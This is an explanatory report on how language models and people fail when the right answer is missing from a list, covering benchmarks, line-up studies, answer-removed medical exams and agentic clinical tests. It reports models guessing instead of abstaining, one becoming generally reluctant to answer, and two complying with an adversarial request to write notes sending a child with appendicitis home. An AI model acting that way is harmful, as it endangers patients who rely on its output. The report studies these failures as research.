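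Nine models worked on 1,500 problems and produced 50,340 hypotheses, or about 3.7 per model for each problem. If that total includes the three failures that ended each run, the models averaged fewer than one acceptable hypothesis per problem. Models with around 70 billion parameters, which were large open models at the time, produced hypotheses that fitted the observations only about 20% of the time. Larger models did not reliably produce more varied lists. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better at such puzzles.

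He and colleagues also found that conventional scoring, which accepts only one reference answer, would have marked about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. Training a model against a single reference answer may therefore teach it to stop at one explanation. He and colleagues instead trained smaller models on GEAR's scores, which need no reference answer, and the models' hypotheses became more accurate and more varied.

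A list can also have too many entries without covering more ground. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, test whether models find the simplest explanation. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, contains more than 2,000 questions about invented worlds, each with a hierarchy of kinds, such as cats within mammals. A program hides some of the facts, and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. The score is

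quality = (average number of uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average number of uses per hidden fact),

where a "use" is a step in the proof of some observation. If the hypotheses fail to explain everything, the score is 0.

In Sun and Saparov's example, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times. A model might find the first two but replace the third with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and add that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses explain everything, but they are used ten times in total, an average of two each compared with three for the hidden facts, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

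All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and o3, scored above 80% when the hierarchy had a single level and one fact was hidden. Accuracy fell as the hierarchy grew deeper and more facts were hidden. The models still often found hypotheses that explained every observation, but these were not the simplest ones. A list of causes with the same fault would have several narrow entries where one broader entry belongs. For example, an agent might list a slow query, a slow backup and a slow report as separate candidates and miss the failing disk that caused all three.

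Preferring simple explanations can also lead a model to miss a cause. Sun and Saparov built their worlds so that the simplest explanation is the true one, but that isn't guaranteed for real failures. If a traffic surge and a slow database brought the shop down together, a model that accepted only one cause would have left the other off its list.

Something similar happens in *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about patients with more than one condition. In some cases, the two conditions are equally severe, and the consultation opens with the findings for one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other, and its most common final answer omitted the other, even though the prompt told the models not to stop at one diagnosis. *CLIMB* suggests that a model may treat diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so that evidence for one counts against the other. Doctors,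 too, sometimes stop searching once they have found one diagnosis.

### Did the model miss the right explanation or reject it?

An investigator who names the wrong cause may have left the right one off the list, or may have listed it and then chosen another. A longer list helps with the first error, and better tests of the candidates help with the second. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) point out in *AbductionBench* that a wrong final answer doesn't show which error occurred. They ran eight language models on 27 datasets and examined the models' written reasoning as well as their answers.

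On two datasets that used the same material for both tasks, the models did better at picking explanations than at writing them. On ART, a collection of everyday stories, they averaged 84.5% when picking and 38.2% when writing. On e-CARE, a collection of questions about causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%. These results suggest that the models can recognise good explanations they would not have produced. The gap is real enough to worry about, but the figures probably exaggerate it, because guessing between two options already scores 50% and a judge model compared each written explanation with a single reference answer. GEAR showed that this kind of scoring can reject many plausible hypotheses.

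Salimi and colleagues had a judge model score, from 0 to 1, how far the right hypothesis remained under consideration in the written reasoning of three models. The average was 0.36 when the final answer was right and 0.16 when it was wrong. They acknowledge that the score partly reflects whether the answer was correct. A low score can mean that the hypothesis never appeared or that the model soon dropped it. The case studies include both, but Salimi and colleagues don't report how often each occurs. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect its internal computation, so a hypothesis missing from the text could still have influenced the answer.

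Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more diverse hypotheses than reasoning that ended in a right one (0.70 against 0.59), but it covered less of the evidence and compared the candidates less thoroughly. This doesn't contradict GEAR, which counts only hypotheses that fit the observations. It does suggest that asking a model for more ideas will lengthen the list without necessarily adding the right explanation. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably solve this problem. It helped when a model could derive the explanation from premises, but it often lowered scores on open-ended tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on one such task fell from 76.7% to 64.7%.

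The benchmark also shows that a list may change little once a model has made its first guess. In one task, the model has to name the group behind a cyberattack. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a group after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 runs, it named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Most of the unchanged answers were wrong, since even the best model ended with 44% correct.

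Fault-finding was the hardest task. For each case in a dataset of cloud failures, a model had to choose which diagnostic tools to run, then name both the type of fault and the faulty component. The best score was 10%, and four of the eight models solved nothing. Salimi and colleagues turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for these multi-turn tasks and ran each case once. The eight models also did not include the strongest ones available in November 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best agents can do, but they show how far performance can drop when a model has to come up with the candidate diagnoses itself.

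### When the AI's list lacks the right answer

Few studies have given professionals an AI-made list known to lack the right answer. The most direct is a Japanese trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. A further analysis of its data, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), describes the set-up. Twenty-two physicians read 16 written cases and gave up to three diagnoses for each. One group also saw a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system that had questioned the patient beforehand. In half of the cases, the list did not contain the right diagnosis.

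| | With the AI's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Right diagnosis missing | 30.7% correct | 38.6% correct |
| All cases | 57.4% correct | 56.3% correct |

The pattern is what one would expect if a good list helps, an incomplete one misleads, and the two effects cancel out, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Each percentage in the row for missing diagnoses is based on 88 answers. By a rough calculation that ignores that each physician gave several of these answers, the effect of an incomplete list could be anywhere from 22 percentage points of harm to 6 of benefit.

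The result in the right-hand column is clearer. These physicians never saw the AI's lists, yet they got 72.7% of the cases right when the AI had listed the right diagnosis and only 38.6% when it had not. The AI tended to miss the diagnoses that physicians also found hard. There were only eight cases of each kind, so this could be due to how the cases were selected. If the pattern holds more widely, an AI's list is most likely to be incomplete in the cases where its reader is least able to notice.

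Incomplete lists are common in practice. According to *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, the right diagnosis appeared in only half of the top-ten lists from AI Monshin, a system that takes a patient's history before the consultation. The study's evidence on whether incomplete lists mislead doctors is mixed. Diagnostic errors were twice as common when the list contained the right diagnosis as when it didn't, though this difference may be chance. But in one of the 69 cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis, the physician's wrong diagnosis was on it, so the list may have misled the physician. The doctors in the study examined real patients, so they had much more information than a written case and a list would provide.

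Doctors can defer to an AI even when they know all the possible answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

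Every radiologist in this experiment knew the whole scale, so no answer was missing. The experiment measured how far people follow a suggestion, unlike the fault-tree studies, in which the credibility of the source explained none of the effect. A user of an AI's list may both fail to think of the missing cause and trust the system that left it out.

Studies of whether language models help physicians give mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. It also cites a later trial that found a modest benefit in patient care tasks. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists from language models helped less experienced physicians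 but not specialists. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced the benefit, and having the models reason further did not restore it.

Fluent, assured language may make readers more likely to accept a model's list, but none of the studies in the 2026 review tested this directly. Researchers could easily adapt the fault-tree experiment to do so. They could have a language model write a full list of diagnoses, remove half of the entries for some of the doctors, and ask all the doctors how likely it is that the correct diagnosis is missing from their list.

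## Tests in which the right answer has been removed

Researchers have already run simpler versions of that experiment, in which the list is a set of answer options. They take a question with one correct option, delete that option and see whether the respondent still picks one of the others. A respondent who knows the answer should notice that it is missing and abstain, which means declining to choose because no option has enough support. A respondent who only compares the options with one another will always pick the most plausible one left. Psychologists tested eyewitnesses this way decades before anyone tested language models.

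### A line-up without the culprit

The psychologist Gary Wells published an experiment in 1993 in which 200 people witnessed a staged crime and then looked at a line-up of photographs. Some saw six people, including the culprit. The others saw the same line-up with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced. All of them had been told that the culprit might or might not be there. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) reprints the results.

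| Witness picked | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54% | – |
| Person 2 | 13% | 38% |
| One of the other four | 12% | 30% |
| No one | 21% | 32% |

When the culprit's photograph was in the line-up, 54% of witnesses picked him and 21% picked no one. If everyone who picked him had recognised him, the share picking no one would have risen to 75% when his photograph was removed, but it rose only to 32%. This suggests that about four in five of the witnesses who picked the culprit would have picked an innocent person if he had been missing. The estimate is rough because different people saw the two line-ups.

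Wells attributes this to relative judgment, in which witnesses look for the person in the line-up who most resembles the culprit. This method can never lead them to conclude that the culprit is absent. An absolute judgment can, because it compares each person with the witness's memory. Some witnesses describe their choice as elimination, ruling out the other five by number, "so it must be number 3". In a study by Dunning and Stern, witnesses who described their decision this way were more likely to be wrong than those who said that a face had "just popped out".

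Two changes to the line-up procedure help. The first is to warn witnesses that the culprit might be absent and give them a printed option for choosing no one. Malpass and Devine found in 1981 that 33% of witnesses given both picked someone from a line-up without the culprit, compared with 78% of those led to believe he was there. When the culprit was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him, so the warning didn't simply make people reluctant to choose. The second change is to show the photographs one at a time and have the witness decide about each before seeing the next. Witnesses then can't just pick the best match, and they distinguish much better between line-ups with and without the culprit.

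### Medical questions with the answer deleted

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran this kind of test on five language models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of each set, mixed the altered questions with the intact ones, and did not tell the models that any had been altered.

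The test explicitly allowed abstention. The prompt told the model to respond as a careful clinician and fill in four fields: a letter from A to D or a blank, a code for abstaining, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short rationale. In a second run, the researchers added a safety prompt that required the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The added prompt also stated that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess".

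The table shows how often each model still chose an option on the answer-removed items.

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

On average, the models chose an option about 70% of the time on both sets, and about 48% of the time with the safety prompt. The prompt rarely made four of the five models abstain on questions they could answer, as their accuracy on intact items fell by an average of only 1.0 percentage point. Grok 3 improved the most on the answer-removed items but lost more accuracy on the intact ones, so part of its improvement came from a general reluctance to answer.

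Some of the choices counted as errors may have been defensible. Medical exams often ask for the best answer, and deleting it can leave a second-best answer that a doctor would accept. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions and had a clinician check whether any remaining option was right. The clinician found that only 68 of the questions had no correct option left. Handler and colleagues report no such check.

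If 32% of their items were also unsound, and the models chose an option on every one of those, the models would have chosen an option on about 56% of the sound items, and on just under 25% with the safety prompt. The main finding still holds after this correction, but the size of the problem is less certain than it appears from the table, especially with the safety prompt.

The design also can't show whether a model knew the deleted answer, because the intact and answer-removed items were different questions. A model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing, though it should still abstain because it doesn't know.

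### Open-ended questions and a wider meaning of "premature closure"

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on questions without answer options. They took 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 from a harder sequel, in which physicians had tried to provoke unsafe answers. A language model judged whether each response committed to an answer when it should instead have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty, urged the patient to seek care, or refused. The table shows how often the responses did this.

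| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench, safety prompt | Adversarial | Adversarial, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

The HealthBench average of 30% covers a wide range. When a question lacked important details and showed no sign of danger, the models answered too soon 81% of the time. When it lacked details but the situation might be urgent, they failed to respond with enough caution only 19% of the time. In 250 of the 861 questions, the patient had given enough information, so a direct answer could not count as a failure. The safety prompt didn't make the models hold back more on those questions.

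The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also among the models tested, but their judgments agreed well. The main figures use GPT-5.4's judgments.

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information or considering reasonable alternatives. Handler and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, including compliance with unsafe instructions.

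One patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave almost no context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible diagnoses, some interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. Handler and colleagues present this as a typical case of premature closure, because the model gave specific guidance without enough information. But premature closure in a doctor means settling on one diagnosis too early, and Grok 3 listed many.

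An adversarial query described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, and some responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. This failure is dangerous, but it didn't come from overlooking the right explanation.

The answer-removed items don't fit the medical term "premature closure" neatly either. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early could usually correct the error by asking another question or ordering another test. In these items, the list of options lacks the right answer, and the model has to reject the list using the information it already has.

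The models' rankings also suggest that the tests measure different things. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the answer-removed items and best on the adversarial queries. With only five models, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat "premature closure" as a single trait. The answer-removed items are more relevant to reasoning by elimination. Diagnosis over several turns, where a model must decide when to stop asking questions, requires separate tests.

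### Replacing the answer with "none of the above"

Other researchers replace the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the correct answer. Bedi and colleagues did this with their 68 checked questions, using the wording "None of the other answers", and compared six models' accuracy before and after the change.

| Model | Original question | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
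| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The first two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and their scores fell the least. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would have kept its score, because the underlying medicine had not changed, so the drop points to pattern matching. But the task had changed, because a model needs to recognise a correct diagnosis to pick it from a list, whereas to pick "none" it must either be sure of a diagnosis that isn't listed or find a reason to reject every one that is.

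People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of exams in which average scores fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. The paper also reports tests of 28 models on suitable questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores stayed close to normal when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop.

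The drop was less than a fifth in college mathematics but around half or more in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then see that it isn't listed. In business ethics, it has to weigh the options against one another, as Wells's witnesses did. Most outages are more like business ethics, since an engineer usually can't calculate the cause before looking at the candidates.

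Tam and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions of this kind. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when that option was wrong. The model had learned partly to detect a missing answer and partly to choose "none of the above" more often.

A model can choose "none of the above" correctly by luck. *RealFin* (2026), a test built from financial questions, scores a model's explanation separately from its choice of answer. On English questions whose right answer was "none of the above", several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, chose it more than 85% of the time, but they correctly explained why the question had no answer in only 8–30% of their responses.

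Adding an answer option can draw a model away from an answer it would otherwise give, even when the option is an unrelated word. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding the option "Unknown" to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and using random words instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions changed little.

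Both medical studies tested DeepSeek R1. It chose the printed option "None of the other answers" on 84% of Bedi's questions, but left the choice blank on only 22% of Handler's answer-removed items from the same collection. Unsound items could explain some of this gap, and the prompts differed in other ways too. Still, a printed option seems to make rejecting the list much easier than general permission to abstain does. An agent investigating an outage has no such option unless someone adds one.

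### How often current models guess

The strongest models in these studies are several months old. For newer ones, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by responding that it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort as 59%. In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra ranks second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

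A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate either. A results page from Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined to answer almost every question it did not get right.

These figures measure factual recall, where each question has an answer that the model either knows or doesn't. To notice that a list of causes is incomplete, a model must judge the list, and it might do that badly even if it always admitted when it didn't know a fact. Still, the low rates for the two Gemini models show that a strong model doesn't have to guess often.

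### Can language models eliminate options at all?

A model can't notice that every option on a list is wrong unless it can tell when a single option is wrong. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested this on GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, which are now obsolete. They cut each question to two options and asked for either the correct one or the incorrect one. Identifying one also identifies the other, so a consistent model would score equally well on both tasks.

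On all four collections of questions, every model did worse when it had to name the incorrect option than when it had to name the correct one. The gap was smaller for larger models, and the smaller models often did worse than a coin toss. On one collection, GPT-3.5's reasoned answers to the two prompts agreed 81% of the time, whereas two answers to the direct prompt agreed 97% of the time. When LLaMA-2 eliminated options one after another from longer lists, its accuracy fell with each round. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training texts often explain why an answer is right but seldom why one is wrong.

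Elimination can help if the model never has to name a wrong option. The method in Zhu, Liu and colleagues' *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and all the options, and a program records the probability it gives to each option's letter.
2. The program corrects these probabilities for the model's habit of favouring certain letters.
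3. It removes every option whose log-probability is below the average.
4. The model reads the shortened list, and the most probable option becomes the answer.

Across six models, this raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Asking for incorrect options instead did not work. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 50% to 34% with the better of two such methods.

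Zhu and colleagues' procedure removes an option when the model scores it below the average for the list, even if there is no evidence against it. At least one option always scores as high as the average, so the procedure can never reject the whole list, even if someone deleted the right answer beforehand.

More recent small models are better at eliminating on request. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B by asking them either to select the correct option or to identify the incorrect ones. On a set of MMLU questions, Qwen scored 65.5% when selecting and 65.4% when eliminating, and GLM did slightly better when eliminating. On Chinese medical questions, both models scored about two or three points lower when eliminating.

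But of the MMLU questions that Qwen got right with at least one of the two prompts, it got only 75% right with both. An operator could ask an agent both which cause the evidence supports and which causes it rules out, and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

Gao and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity under the two prompts. They added a meaningless marker to the end of each prompt and recorded the activity at that point. In the middle layers, the activity differed clearly between the prompts. Copying it from one prompt into the other changed some answers and raised accuracy by about one to four points. So these models process the two requests differently, although the requests are logically equivalent. Every question had four options, including the correct answer, so the experiment can't show what either model would do with an incomplete list.

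Models also use elimination to their advantage when nobody asks them to. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured this by pooling the options from several questions. For example, they took five questions about the same passage, each with four options, and had the model match the questions to answers in a single list of all 20. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that had been picking the least implausible of four will do worse, because the list now contains plausible answers to the other questions.

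On one reading test, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 3 percentage points, while the weakest lost 24. The longer list alone did not cause these losses. When the researchers filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the original test.

Taking away all the options has a larger effect. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the average accuracy of twelve models on medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to write the answer. Options can help a model recall the answer as well as allow elimination, and this drop doesn't separate the two effects. Models in *AbductionBench* were similarly better at picking explanations than at writing them.

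### Does the exam format explain the results?

Someone answering an exam question, like someone solving the river-crossing puzzle, can reasonably assume that nothing needed is missing, so picking the most plausible option is sensible. The models might therefore be following exam conventions, and might readily reject a list with no right answer if told they could.

Eltahir and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They deleted the answers to two of every five questions from the pooled list and told the models that a question could have no answer, without saying how often. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights still answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions. The researchers then asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" printed among the options. Every model improved, and the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B answered fell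 from almost 100% to 46%. But Qwen3-8B also chose "none" on 19% of the questions that did have an answer, which it had never done before. The researchers switched off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the models would probably do better in normal use.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested the objection more directly. They removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told the models that a correct choice would earn 4 points, an invalid one would lose 1 point and abstaining would score 0. They looked only at questions that the same model had answered correctly in every earlier run with the correct option present. This avoids the uncertainty in Handler's study about whether a model knew the missing answer.

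Kim and Jung compared prompts that mentioned only the penalty with prompts that also told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. The table shows how often four of the models chose an invalid option on questions they had reliably solved.

| Model | Penalty only | Told that no option may be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 28% |
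| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 46% |

Across all six models in this comparison, the explicit statement cut errors by between a third and about 70%, so a good part of the behaviour does come from the assumption that one option must be right. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference, as one would expect if the models were relying on that assumption. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 1, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 33%. A model that assumes the answer is on the list will often estimate its chances as higher than that.

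The objection doesn't explain why the models still made errors after being told that the list might contain no valid option. GPT-5 chose an invalid option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. The witnesses in Wells's study were also told that the culprit might be absent, and 68% still picked someone.

Mathematics is probably a favourable case here too. On a set of 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option for 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. The two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options, and some questions in other subjects may still have had a defensible answer.

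The plausibility of the remaining options matters too. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two models that answer questions about images. Their performance collapsed when the right option was missing, except on an easy set of dog pictures, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects and both models abstained almost perfectly. The models failed to reject lists of plausible answers, and the causes on an engineer's list are nearly always plausible.

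Questions outside exams can also imply that one of the listed options is right. An operator who asks an agent whether the release, the traffic, the network or the database caused the shop's outage implies, without meaning to, that one of them did. An agent that draws up its own list has no such assurance, but none of these experiments tests whether it would then reject every item more easily.

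## Stopping the search too early in medical diagnosis and fault-finding

An exam question comes with all its options and evidence, so the only decision is which option, if any, to choose. A doctor can order another test and an engineer can open another log, so they also have to decide when to stop looking. If they stop too soon, they may settle on an answer that the next result would have ruled out.

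### Premature closure in medicine

In medicine, stopping the search too early is called premature closure. It overlaps with anchoring (clinging to a first impression despite contrary findings) and search satisficing (ending the search once one plausible explanation turns up).

For *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon collected 100 cases in which internal medicine specialists had made a diagnostic error. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error.

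They found nobody at fault in seven cases. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. Errors of thinking contributed to 74% of cases and organisational problems to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while lack of medical knowledge was uncommon.

These figures don't show how risky it is to stop early, because every case in the collection had gone wrong. A doctor who diagnoses a cold after two questions has also stopped early, and is nearly always right. The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which makes a missed alternative look more obvious than it was. In hindsight, almost any wrong diagnosis can look like premature closure, since the doctor stopped before finding the right one.

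It is fairer to judge the decision to stop by what the investigator knew at the time. Stopping was premature if the expected benefit of another test outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose the operator in the outage has mentioned the security certificate, and the agent now thinks there is a 0.27 probability that it caused the outage. Checking the certificate's expiry date takes one minute, and waking the database engineer for nothing wastes 30. The check has a 0.27 chance of saving those 30 minutes, or about eight minutes on average. Calling the engineer first would therefore be premature, even if the database later turned out to be at fault.

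The calculation works only for tests the agent can think of. Before the operator mentioned the certificate, the agent could have judged that no available test was worth running and stopped, believing this was justified.

### Diagnoses of exclusion

Doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out other diseases, usually because no test confirms it directly. Functional neurological disorder was long a standard example. It causes real weakness, tremor or seizures, but these come from a problem in how the nervous system works, not from damage such as that caused by a stroke. Doctors used to diagnose it when scans and other tests showed nothing abnormal.

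Normal test results, like the agent's eliminations in the outage, can't distinguish the remaining diagnosis from a disease nobody has considered. They also give the doctor no natural stopping point, because there is always another rare disease to exclude.

Neurologists therefore now look for positive signs. One is Hoover's sign, which a doctor can test for in a patient with a weak right leg as follows:

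1. The doctor asks the patient to press the right heel down into the bed, and feels little force.
2. The doctor asks the patient to lift the left leg against resistance. People automatically press down with the other leg when they do this.
3. If the right heel now presses down with normal force, the sign is positive.

A positive result shows that the nerves and muscles can produce the movement, which is hard to reconcile with a stroke or a damaged spinal cord. Such a result is much more likely with a functional disorder than with most diseases the doctor hasn't listed, so it supports the diagnosis in a way that a normal scan can't. Since 2013 the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, has required clinical findings showing that the symptom is incompatible with recognised disease. Gastroenterologists have made a similar change with irritable bowel syndrome, which they now diagnose mainly from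 a characteristic pattern of symptoms and a few tests.

Positive signs can mislead too. Pain can produce a false Hoover's sign, and someone with multiple sclerosis can also have functional weakness, so finding the sign is no reason to stop looking for a second disease. In the outage, slow queries would be a positive sign of a database fault.

### Models that have to ask for the evidence

Most medical tests of language models supply the whole case at once, so they can't show when a model would stop looking for information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented patients, nearly all with blood cancers. Each case had three rounds: a first visit, the early days in hospital, and a final round when genetic results became available. At each turn the model either asked for one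 piece of information or committed to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third and last, where the genetic results mattered most for treatment. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round and 1.8 in the third. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the average was 56%. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Asking too little may therefore cause wrong answers, but stronger models may also be better at both asking and diagnosing.

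One patient was a 78-year-old man with fever, a cough, growing fatigue, breathlessness and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia without requesting any further information. The man was in septic shock, and the emergency treatment it proposed was appropriate, but he also had acute leukaemia. A blood count would have shown leukaemia cells and a severe shortage of normal blood cells. The model included one in its plan but gave its diagnosis before seeing the result. Twenty-two other models recognised the leukaemia in the same round.

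GPT-OSS 20B made a different mistake with a 32-year-old woman who had lymphoma. Its reasoning included the need for a genetic test for a "double hit", a pair of gene rearrangements that calls for more intensive treatment, but it didn't request the test. Instead, it wrote that "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit" (DLBCL is a common type of lymphoma) and chose the standard treatment. The patient did have the double hit. The model made the closed-world assumption by treating a missing test result as a negative one.

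Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 look for reasoning errors in 1,008 written traces from 17 models. It found them in only 8.8% of the traces, most often search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring. The models often gave incomplete or wrong answers, but the labels excluded incomplete investigations, missed findings and wrong diagnoses, which other parts of the test covered. A model that asked for too little information but reasoned sensibly about what it had could therefore be recorded as making no reasoning errors.

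On a separate scale, 91% of the traces met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, so a doctor who checked only the written reasoning would rarely have found much wrong with it.

The models also often failed to correct a poor first diagnosis. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round. This is partly because the last round was marked more strictly, requiring an exact subtype and risk group. Many models had the right disease but never refined it, which is a milder failure than keeping a wrong diagnosis.

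### Wrong answers that later evidence would have corrected

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the timing of a model's answer from its choice of questions. Its 1,050 test cases come from published reports. The model sees ten possible diagnoses, one of them correct, and then receives one finding per turn. After each finding, it either waits or gives a final answer. Because the correct diagnosis is always listed, an incomplete list can't explain a wrong answer.

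Three other language models independently marked the point in each case where the findings first left only the correct diagnosis possible. Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. A case has about 26 findings, and the deciding one comes 21st on average.

In one case, a 56-year-old man had been losing hearing in one ear for a year. The early findings, including a dull, thick eardrum, could suggest fluid behind it. Surgeons then found a muddy, clay-like substance in the middle ear. Only the ninth finding, branching fungal threads under the microscope, identified a ball of fungus. A model that answered after the fifth finding might have given a reasonable account of the evidence so far and still been wrong.

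The nine models in the main experiments answered too early in 16% (Kimi K2.5) to 99% (the small Qwen3-8B) of cases. Extended reasoning made this worse. The table shows how often four of the models answered before the deciding finding, and how accurate their answers were, without and with extended reasoning.

| Model | Answered too early | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% → 100% | 11% → 11% |
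| Qwen3-32B | 35% → 100% | 59% → 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% → 94% | 73% → 37% |
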